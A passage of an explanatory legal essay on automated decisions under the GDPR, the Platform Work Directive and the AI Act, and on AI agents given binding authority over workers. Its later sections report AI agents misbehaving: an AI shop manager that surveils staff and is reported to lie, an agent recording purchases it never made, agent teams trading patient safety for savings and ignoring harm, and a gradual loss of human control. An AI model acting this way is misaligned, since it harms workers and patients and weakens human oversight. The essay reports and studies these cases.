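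The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The EU court was also concerned that counting only the refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the bank would not know how the score worked and the agency would not have to explain it.

A *legal effect* changes someone's rights, for example by ending a contract. A *similarly significant effect* is vaguer, but the GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of online credit and online recruitment without human involvement. The sums can be small. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the EU court ruled on the basis that Article 22 applied.

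### The contract exception and the safeguards

Companies may still make a solely automated decision if a law authorises it, if the person has explicitly consented, or if it is necessary for making or carrying out a contract with that person. The last exception matters most to platforms and insurers, because they have contracts with the people they score.

How much the exception for automated decisions "necessary" for a contract allows depends on what "necessary" means. A platform that matches 100,000 riders and drivers an hour cannot do so by hand. But if it closes 200 accounts a week and a careful review takes 30 minutes, reviewing every closure would take 100 hours a week, or about three full-time employees. The platform would struggle to show that it had to automate those decisions.

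A company that relies on consent or on the contract exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A solely automated decision based on sensitive data, such as medical records, generally needs explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, so a European health insurer could not rely on its contract with the patient alone.

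People also have a right to information about how the decision was made. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to the customer's data. A bare formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. A suspended driver might learn, for example, that the account would have stayed open with three fewer flagged trips. If the company claims the answer would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

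### A route is an instruction, not a decision about the driver

If a contract requires a driver to follow a routing program's instructions and the program sends the driver down a flooded track, the driver could argue that the instruction had a legal effect because it changed what the driver was obliged to do. A court would probably reject this argument for ordinary routes, because accepting it would mean that every routine direction needed a legal basis and a right of appeal.

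The program may also have used no data about the driver. The GDPR governs the processing of *personal data*, which is information about an identifiable human being. A route contains customers' addresses, which are personal data, but it is not a decision about those customers. If the program computed the route from addresses and traffic alone, any other driver in the same van would have received the same one.

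The answer may change if the instruction depends on who receives it. If a program gives a driver 20 extra stops because they worked quickly last month, it has used their data to decide how hard they will work today.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 on cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. It held that Uber's automated systems for allocating rides and setting fares made decisions covered by Article 22, because they affected drivers' incomes. A lower court had thought that allocating rides did not affect drivers enough for Article 22 to apply. The appeal court reached a similar conclusion about the fraud scores and earnings profiles that Ola used when allocating rides. These rulings concern who gets which work and for how much, so they do not cover instructions to take a particular road.

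The sanction for departing from an instruction is much easier to bring within Article 22 than the instruction itself, because the sanction is a decision about the person. If a platform automatically deducts €200 from a driver's pay for leaving the route, the deduction changes what the driver can claim under the contract. A lower Amsterdam court took this view of Ola's automatic deductions from a driver's earnings in 2021.

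Lower scores are harder to classify. A score that falls from 98 to 97 with no further consequence probably does not count as a significant effect. If the platform offers fewer jobs to drivers with low scores, the size of the loss matters. A driver who earns €800 a week and gets 30% less work loses €240 a week, which is hard to call insignificant. A 1% cut would cost the same driver only €8 a week.

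| What the software produces | Does Article 22 probably apply? |
| --- | --- |
| A route based only on traffic and addresses | No |
| An automatic deduction for leaving the route | Yes |
| Much less work for drivers who often leave the route | Yes |
| Cancellation of a motorist's policy because of a telematics score | Yes, unless a person really decides |
| An end date for a patient's care that staff may not change | Yes |
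| A spraying date for a farm that a company owns | No |

A driver who turns back from the flooded track can challenge the €200 deduction under Article 22, but a driver who obeys and wrecks the van has nothing to challenge under that article because no sanction was imposed.

### If staff may not depart from a score

Binding instructions can also affect customers and patients, through the staff who carry them out. A company may say that its decisions are not solely automated because an employee signs each one. There is an argument against that defence:

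1. A decision is solely automated if no person has a meaningful influence on it.
2. An employee who may not depart from a score has no meaningful influence on a decision that follows from the score.
3. The company's contracts forbid its employees to depart from the score.
4. So the decision about the customer or patient is solely automated, even though an employee signs it.

European regulators say in guidance that human oversight of automated decisions must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied much the same standard to Uber. Uber said its staff had reviewed signs of fraud before it closed drivers' accounts, but the court concluded that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

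The second premise does not account for what employees do before the program produces a score. A nurse who records that a patient can walk 50 metres, when the patient can walk only five, may influence the result more than anyone who later signs it. Judging how well a patient walks might therefore count as meaningful involvement, although copying a date of birth into a form does not. The premise is most likely to hold where the program uses records that no employee had to interpret.

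Most disputes would probably concern the third premise, because few contracts flatly prohibit employees from departing from the score. A company can instead allow departures but evaluate employees on how rarely they make them, as families allege UnitedHealth did with its 1% target. Employees would then have formal discretion that they might not be able to use. The GDPR does not apply to that American dispute, but a European insurer could set a similar target.

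A regulator could learn more by reviewing a sample of cases for clear mistakes than by counting how often staff depart from the score. If staff depart from it in 20 of 10,000 cases, the score may almost always be right, or staff may be afraid to disagree with it. But if the score was clearly wrong in 200 of the 10,000 cases and staff corrected 20 of those, they let 90% of the mistakes through.

A company could also let employees refer doubtful cases to a supervisor who is free to depart from the score. That is a good defence for the cases the supervisor really examines, but it does little for a patient whose case nobody refers.

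If one company produces the score and another uses it, *SCHUFA* requires the customer to prove only that the second company relied heavily on the score, not that its staff had no choice. It is less clear that this helps if one company both produces the score and makes the decision, because the customer then knows whom to ask and the gap in legal protection that worried the court does not arise.

Even if the argument succeeds, strict rules are not necessarily illegal. A clerk who must refuse any loan above four times the applicant's income also has no discretion, but no software has assessed the applicant. And a solely automated decision can be lawful under the contract exception.

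In that case, though, the customer can demand human intervention from someone who is free to change the result. A company can therefore require its front-line staff to follow a score, but it cannot require this of everyone. This limit is probably the argument's most useful consequence. It protects the customer or patient but gives the employee no right to depart from the score.

### The Platform Work Directive

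The EU's Platform Work Directive avoids some of these difficulties because it also covers automated systems that only support decisions, so a platform cannot escape most of the directive's rules by having a person sign off on decisions. The directive applies to businesses that organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request, at least partly online, and that use automated monitoring or decision-making. Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, point out that a platform keeps its obligations even if it uses an intermediary, such as a small delivery firm. The directive would not normally cover a poultry company, motor insurer or hospital.

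Its rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees:

- **Information.** Platforms must tell people which kinds of decisions their systems take or support, and which main factors count and how much.
- **Explanation and review.** People can ask for an explanation of a decision and for a human to review it, and the platform must answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the person's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer adequate compensation.
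- **Decisions reserved to humans.** Only a human may restrict, suspend or close an account or end the contract, or take any other decision that is equally harmful.
- **Oversight.** The staff who oversee the systems must have the authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so.

The protection for oversight staff directly addresses the problem of a reviewer who is formally allowed to disagree but is not free to do so in practice. It does not cover the driver who receives the instruction.

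Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. The survey relies on workers' own accounts, and the directive doesn't apply in Texas, but the figures suggest that human review before a suspension starts would keep some workers from wrongly losing income.

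The directive's safety rules are narrower, protecting only people with an employment relationship. Platforms must assess the risks that their automated systems pose to these workers, such as accidents and stress, and take measures to prevent harm. In Human Rights Watch's research in a dozen countries, drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. If they are self-employed, the directive lets them ask how the rating works, but its safety rules do not cover them.

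More drivers may count as employees in future. According to *EU Platform Work Directive* (Alvarado Caycho, 2026), the law will presume an employment relationship if the facts show control and direction, and the platform must then prove otherwise. Detailed binding instructions could be part of the evidence of control and direction, as they are in American injury cases. An Irish employment lawyer quoted by Parekh and Bell expects platforms to rebut the presumption in many cases.

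Most countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for putting the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli report that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

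Germany shows how much national law still has to settle. Its upper house asked the government in autumn 2026 for a bill that would make food-delivery platforms employ their riders directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports such a requirement as a remedy for subcontracting. The directive also requires platforms to consult workers' representatives about their algorithms. But in January 2026 Germany's Federal Labour Court held that a delivery area run purely through an app is not an "establishment" that can have its own works council. Parekh and Bell note that such workers may therefore be unable to use the usual route for consultation.

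Until late countries act, drivers there will depend mainly on the GDPR, which applies directly throughout the EU.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. The new text would say when companies may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that this abandons a general ban to make automated decisions easier.

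Member states' governments were less keen on the new structure. By March 2026 they seemed to have dropped it, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the wording about a person's right, but its preamble still said that a company may automate a decision that a human could also make.

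The platform that closes 200 accounts a week could then no longer lose the contract exception merely because three employees could do the work, although drivers could still ask for human intervention afterwards. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that, when the Dutch authority fined Uber, the authority's deputy chair said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". A review beforehand can prevent the loss of income that a driver would suffer while waiting three weeks for a later one.

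Platforms would gain less from the change than insurers and lenders would, because the Platform Work Directive separately requires a human to decide whether to close an account.

Article 22 has not changed yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and it may differ from the May draft. The proposal has attracted more than 1,000 amendments in the European Parliament (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), and only then can the two sides negotiate.

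### Britain and California

The United Kingdom has already relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data-protection changes took effect in February 2026, companies may automate most decisions that significantly affect people, using almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for processing personal data. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records.

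The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". That wording supports the argument that a decision is solely automated when staff may not depart from a score, but winning that argument now achieves less. A British motorist who proves that an insurer's program cancelled a policy on its own will usually gain the right to a review, not a finding that the cancellation was unlawful. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

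California's privacy regulator has adopted a more precise test. Its rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A company can show human involvement only if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A contract that forbids every reviewer to depart from the output would fail the last requirement.

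The Californian rules took effect in January 2026, but companies that already use automated decision-making technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main requirements. They must give notice before using it for significant decisions, explain how it reached a result if asked, and usually let people opt out, though in some cases they can offer an appeal to a human instead. Significant decisions include those about lending, health care, hiring, pay, suspension and dismissal, as well as independent contractors' opportunities and pay. Motor insurance is not on the list. The rules also exempt smaller companies and much of the medical information that other privacy laws protect.

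### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the design and use of *high-risk* AI systems, whether or not a decision is solely automated. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can understand the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The Act mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

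High-risk uses include monitoring workers and allocating tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. A program that gives faster drivers more stops could qualify, but one that plans routes from traffic data probably would not. High-risk uses also include pricing life and health insurance, but not car insurance.

The Act also does not require the company to let the person who receives an instruction override it. A platform could give that power to an office employee who oversees 500 drivers and cannot see the water in front of any of them. This might satisfy the Act's wording yet do little for a driver who has to decide within a minute.

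The oversight duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes managing workers, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, which can include medical devices. The Council gave final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the delay has been in force since July.

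### Companies, missing data and compensation

The GDPR protects people, not companies. Suppose two neighbours grow peas for the same processor, one in her own name and the other through a limited company. The processor's program automatically cuts both payments because the growers sprayed a day late. The first farmer may have a claim under Article 22, but her neighbour's company does not. A small delivery firm whose rate falls because of an automated score also has no claim under that article, even though the score is built from data about individual drivers.

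An explanation may also leave out what went wrong. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court required the company to explain how it had used the customer's data. But the driver on the mudflats needs to know that the routing program had no tide data, a fact unrelated to the driver's personal data. Disclosure orders in a lawsuit over a defective product would be more useful to the driver.

Most of these rights also give people information or a new decision, not money. Uber's €825 million fine does not go to the drivers whose accounts the company closed. Those drivers can claim compensation under the GDPR, but they have to prove that Uber's violation caused their loss. If a driver earning €700 a week was suspended for three weeks and a careful reviewer would have restored the account at once, the lack of review cost the driver €2,100. If the reviewer would have upheld the suspension, it is much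 harder to show that the lack of review caused any lost earnings.

Other laws can prohibit unfair sanctions that Article 22 would only open to review. In 2020 a court in Bologna held that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders who missed work, because it cut their access to shifts even if they had been ill or on strike. Simet and Bacciarelli cite the case as an example of an algorithm punishing collective action. The ruling concerned how the system treated riders, so having a person approve each penalty would not have solved the problem.

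## Giving binding authority to more capable AI agents

European data-protection law mostly assumes that a human reviewer can improve on a program's decision. That becomes less likely as programs improve. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can give instructions. If an agent makes better decisions than the people it directs, letting them depart from its instructions could do more harm than good.

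### The argument for obeying a better agent

A company that wants stricter obedience could argue as follows:

1. On average, the agent makes better decisions than the people it instructs.
2. On average, results get worse when those people override it.
3. A contract should bind people to whatever gives the best results on average.
4. So the contract should bind people to follow the agent.

The first premise is true of only some tasks, though this is changing quickly. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that lets AI agents run small businesses, concluded in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its agents were "clearly not ready" to manage businesses alone, because they handled small tasks well but planned badly. By June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that humans could do much better than the agent running its vending machine (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office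 launched an AI-run vending machine*).

Workload also affects how well these agents perform. In a test Lichtenberg describes, about 25 journalists sent requests to one of them. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made and then ordered everything the night before the event. The goods arrived just in time. Petersson says the agents do best in simple operations and that shops and cafés are harder.

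Field studies give the second premise mixed support. Human discretion did harm in most bail decisions but helped in choosing Senegal's tax audits. Those studies mostly tested narrow programs. With better agents, a larger share of overrides will be mistaken, even if people judge as well as before. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 routes were wrong, and 13% of the drivers' overrides were right. If a better agent gets only five routes wrong, the same drivers would make 212 overrides, and about three of them (1.4%) would be right.

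The second premise is about results, so that doesn't make it true. If each wrong route would cause $50,000 of damage, 1.4% is still about ten times the share that has to be right to break even.

The third premise is the weakest. A company could get most of the benefit by giving advice, or by blocking only the worst overrides, as Zalando did with its discounts. The average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. A routing agent might save a platform $100,000 a year in fuel and wreck one driver's uninsured $20,000 van. A better average result is a poor reason to make the driver pay for the van.

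### When the average misleads

An agent can be very accurate overall and still have a high chance of being wrong in a particular case. Suppose it sends 100 of 100,000 drivers down flooded roads. Of those 100 drivers, 90 can see water, as can 100 others on roads where it is too shallow to matter. The agent is right 99.9% of the time, but a driver who sees water has a 47% chance (90 of 190) of being on a flooded road.

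The objection to making an agent's instructions binding is strong only where the person still knows something the agent doesn't. A more capable agent might have a camera on the van, for example, and judge the depth of water on a road better than the driver.

Agents can also make the same mistake everywhere at once. Suppose 10,000 drivers choose their own routes and 1% go wrong each day, making about 100 mistakes a day. An agent directing them all might go wrong on only one day in 200, but give every driver the same bad instruction that day. That averages 50 mistakes a day, half as many, but all 10,000 happen on the same day, and few recovery services or insurers could cope. If the drivers are allowed to stop and 60% notice the danger, 4,000 go wrong instead. The first refusals could also warn the company, which can then correct the mistake for everyone.

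An agent may also pursue something other than its task. Andon Labs found that its 2025 agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of making a profit. That was fairly harmless, but an agent that learns to maximise on-time deliveries might send vans through places a careful dispatcher would avoid. Its bad instructions would mostly come when its learned goal conflicts with the company's, so a good record on ordinary days would be weak evidence that its instructions are safe in those situations.

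People also have aims of their own, like the cancer doctors who earn more from expensive drugs. But an agent's aims can have wider effects, because an agent can direct a whole fleet while a driver controls only one van.

### Agents that already manage people

Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude, has run a San Francisco shop called Andon Market since April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. But Andon Labs formally employs every worker, on guaranteed pay, so it is the contracting party and, in the terms used here, the instructing party.

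In July 2026 Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, but the policy was no longer in its working memory, and Luna recovered it only after someone at Andon Labs asked it to look for the handbook. Luna first suggested formal warnings, and chose dismissal only after Andon Labs' staff said they had already spoken to the worker several times without success. This account is from 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of TIME's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026). Stan adds that humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

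Andon Labs calls this the first known case of a language model, acting as a manager, making the final decision to fire someone. That seems too strong, because people raised the question, supplied the fact that changed Luna's answer, and could have refused to act on that answer.

The worker had also shown poor judgement in overriding Luna. Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the worker went to buy snacks on the company card after Luna had withdrawn its approval. On another occasion, Luna told the worker to "STOP" because nobody else was minding the shop. But Luna's judgement was also uneven, as it recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview.

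The shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, and Petersson thinks Luna's leniency and business judgement may both have contributed. New shops often lose money, and nobody ran the same shop with a human manager for comparison. By December Luna was also running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, according to KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026).

Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm through another agent, Mona, which is built on Google's Gemini. Euronews (2026) reports that Mona obtained the permits, interviewed applicants and hired the baristas. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot be a party to the baristas' contracts, so their employer is presumably Andon Labs or a company it set up. The café passed an inspection by Swedish labour authorities.

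Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona, an AI agent that ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas also kept a "Hall of Shame", a shelf displaying Mona's oddest purchases. They were evidently free to argue, but if a contract had required them to cook as instructed, their only protection would have been a safety exception.

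Other arrangements may have no employer like Andon Labs. *RentAHuman.ai* (Pereira, 2026) describes a platform through which AI agents hire people for physical tasks. The contracting party would have to be the platform or whoever operates the agent. An injured worker may first have to find out which, and the operator could be a small company abroad with no insurance.

### Instructions that change by the hour

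Someone who works for an AI agent may get instructions about almost anything, not just delivery routes. This weakens the argument that signing a contract means agreeing to every later instruction. Luna, an AI agent, writes in the post *On Running a Real Business* that it sets the staff's schedules without prior approval and refers some problems to "the Board".

Frequent changes also produce contradictions. Luna had a written rule about lateness, but 凤凰网 reports that the agent had told staff not to worry too much about being late. Contract law often requires a party that has stopped enforcing a term to give notice before enforcing it again. A colleague may remind a human manager of a forgotten rule, but at Andon Market the agent was the manager, wrote the handbook and was responsible for remembering it.

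Luna also watches its staff through security cameras, and OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists this surveillance among the harms in the case. When one agent writes a rule, monitors compliance and recommends the sanction, a mistake in the rule can lead to a dismissal without anyone else noticing the error.

Timing also matters after an accident. An agent might tell a driver at 3:00 to take the coast road, then at 3:20 to go inland. If the van floods at 3:15, the driver needs a record of what the app displayed at that time.

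### Who answers for an agent's instructions

American law generally treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it, so a company cannot blame its AI agent the way it might blame an outsider. Scholz's theory of algorithms as constructive agents leads to a similar result for contracts.

An injured person may find it harder to hold a company liable when an AI agent, rather than a human manager, gave the instruction that led to the injury. If a human manager carelessly sends a worker onto a weak roof and the worker drops a tile on a passer-by, the company is vicariously liable for the manager's negligence, however carefully it chose the manager. An AI agent cannot be negligent in law, so the passer-by may have to prove that the company was careless in choosing or supervising the agent, or that the software was a defective product. Courts could remove this difference by treating the agent's instruction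 as the company's own act and asking whether a careful manager would have given it.

Some protection can come from the software around the agent. Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argues that ordinary software design, such as dividing a system between clients and servers, can address several of the problems that agency law covers, perhaps constraining an AI agent more strongly than the law constrains a human one. For example, a separate dispatch server could block any van route across a tidal path, even if the agent requested it, though such safeguards work only for dangers that someone anticipated.

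*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build agents to refuse illegal acts. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that agents should refuse even when their users tell them to break the law. Orchard software built this way would refuse to send an illegal pesticide rate to a sprayer, so the farmer would not have to spot the error.

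The law does not currently impose duties on AI agents, so strictly speaking they have none to obey. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) compares saying that AI agents should follow the law to saying that cows should. The paper proposes giving agents legal duties without making them legal persons. A developer could instead train an agent to act as if it had the legal duties of a human in its position. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) examines legal precedents for duties without personhood but questions whether developers can make legal compliance technically reliable.

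In a discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an early version of the idea, one reader objected that an agent that follows human preferences would obey any good law anyway. The author replied that most people would still rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law. Binding instructions are another reason to want law-following agents, because an agent that follows its company's preferences may neglect the driver and the pedestrian, whom the law protects.

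An AI agent that refuses to order illegal acts could still give many dangerous instructions, because driving down a flooded track, for example, is often legal. Its refusals also wouldn't cover the medical bills of people injured while following its other instructions.

### Bayern's company that follows an algorithm

A company can bind itself to follow software. An American limited liability company (LLC) has an operating agreement that sets out how it makes decisions. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) argues that such an agreement can give legal effect to an algorithm's output.

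To put an algorithm in control of a company, one person sets up an LLC, adopts an operating agreement saying that the company will act as the algorithm determines, and then withdraws. The company then has no members, but it can still own property and make contracts. Every decision follows the algorithm, and no human inside the company has authority to depart from it.

One objection is that the law requires a company to have a member. Dilendorf's *Forming and operating a Wyoming DAO LLC* (2021) describes a Wyoming rule that a company with no members generally has to dissolve unless someone names a new one within 90 days. Bayern (2019) argues, however, that having a single member with formal power to change the agreement makes little practical difference, especially if a contract forbids that person to use the power.

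Others expect courts to block the technique because it departs too far from legal experience or because judges fear robots. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) rejects that objection. American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so one permissive state might be enough. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2021) accepts that Bayern has shown how to put an algorithm in control of a company.

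The objection about responsibility seems stronger than the technical ones. Victims may collect little from a company run by an AI agent, as with an underinsured contractor, unless someone else is liable, such as the person who set it up. There is also no human manager to imprison if the company commits a crime.

In a milder version, the company still has members. A delivery firm's operating agreement could require it to accept every route an AI agent sets, and allow changes to that requirement only with an investor's consent. The owner would keep the firm but could not tell its drivers to turn back.

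### Losing influence one contract at a time

Each step towards obeying an AI agent can look sensible. A firm might let the agent plan routes, then assign shifts, then recommend dismissals. Das Acevedo (2026), in *AI at Work*, notes that software replaced people in tasks such as payroll decades ago and that companies now use it to recruit and hire.

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that many such transfers of authority to AI could erode human influence over the economy, the state and other major systems, and could end in an existential catastrophe. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces both, institutions have less reason to serve people. Humans could lose control without a hostile AI, a sudden breakthrough or anyone deciding that they should.

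Competition could push companies to give AI agents binding authority. Petersson warns established companies about "AI-first" rivals with almost no staff. If checking an agent's instructions raises a firm's prices by 3%, the firm may lose work to a rival that does not check, even if both owners would prefer to keep the checks.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. People might resist, or lawmakers might step in, as the EU did when it required that humans make the decision to close a platform worker's account. Owners can also take back a delegated task, as people do when they change accountants.

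Binding instructions can make it harder to take authority back from an AI agent, because staff lose practice and the company loses evidence of the agent's mistakes. After five years, the agent's record may look excellent partly because nobody has tried anything else. A routing contract can contribute to a loss of human influence that is difficult to reverse, though this loss is far smaller than an existential catastrophe.

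### Teams of agents and a safety lead

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, so an instruction may come from a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine at building a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

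The program was supposed to catch 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between meeting the safety target and meeting the cost target. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach the safety target would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

Teams of agents chose savings more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. In a second task, which involved a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will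 behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different job.

One agent in each team managed the project and assigned each of the other eight a piece of the program. The agents often did not test the whole program, and when they noticed harm outside their own piece, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*. In the sepsis task, 84% of the gap was accounted for by whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The link was weaker for the recommender.

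Naming one agent *safety lead*, with authority to change any part of the program, helped with most models. Adding a written safety specification made the improvement more reliable. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, and neither did telling all of them that they were personally responsible for safety.

The experiments used only Claude models, with goals that conflicted by design. The safety lead was an agent, so the results don't show that a human in the role would do as well, particularly one who had to keep up with eight agents. They do suggest that a driver should not assume that some part of a large system has checked the whole route.

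### Four ways to write the contract

A contract can leave an agent in charge of most decisions and still protect the people who carry them out. Four kinds of term do this in different ways:

| Term | What it protects against | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A safety exception | Dangers the person can see | Disputes about what was reasonable |
| Penalty-free override with a recorded reason | Any mistake the person notices | Time, and many mistaken overrides |
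| A named human who can suspend instructions | One error that reaches everyone | Staff, and false alarms that stop all work |
| Liability that follows the power to instruct | Losses from obeying | Higher prices, and disputes about causes |

A *safety exception* lets people depart from an instruction if they have reasonable grounds to think it is dangerous, as the BIMCO clause does for ships. If drivers use the exception on 20 of 1,000 routes and each detour costs $20, the total is $400, far less than the cost of one wrecked van. The exception doesn't cover a farmer who thinks a spraying date will ruin the crop but endanger nobody.

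A *penalty-free override* lets people reject an agent's instruction without penalty if they record why. This protection can be expensive. If 10,000 drivers each override one instruction a week and spend three minutes recording the reason, at $25 an hour, the recording costs $12,500 a week. If each override also leads to a $20 detour, the detours cost another $200,000. The company would need to prevent about four $50,000 accidents a week to offset these costs. The term suits farmers and doctors better than drivers, because farmers and doctors make fewer decisions and have more time for each. The records also help the company improve the agent. However, the override is no longer penalty-free if the number of times someone uses it later affects their score.

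A named person with the power to suspend instructions is the best protection against an error that affects many workers at once. Covering the role day and night takes about five people, or $400,000 a year at $80,000 each. Stopping 10,000 drivers for an hour costs $250,000 in wages. If following faulty instructions would cause $5 million of damage, suspending them is worthwhile once the chance of an error exceeds 5%.

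That person has to find out quickly, and drivers' recorded reasons could help. Twenty reports of water within ten minutes would be hard to ignore. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but whoever oversees the system also needs protection from bosses who would hold false alarms against them.

*Liability that follows the power to instruct* makes the company pay for harm caused by following its instructions, much as charterers generally indemnify shipowners. The company then has a reason to improve the agent even if its contractors have little money. It will probably charge customers more, and it may try to relabel its instructions as advice. Both sides will also argue about whether the instruction or careless driving caused a crash.

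On its own, this term can make drivers more obedient. In the flooded-track example, the driver's only financial reason to turn back was the potential $2,000 loss. If the company covers that loss, a driver who cares only about money will never turn back. The company should therefore also waive the charge for leaving the route when drivers have reasonable grounds to stop, and withhold the indemnity from those who drive into obvious danger.
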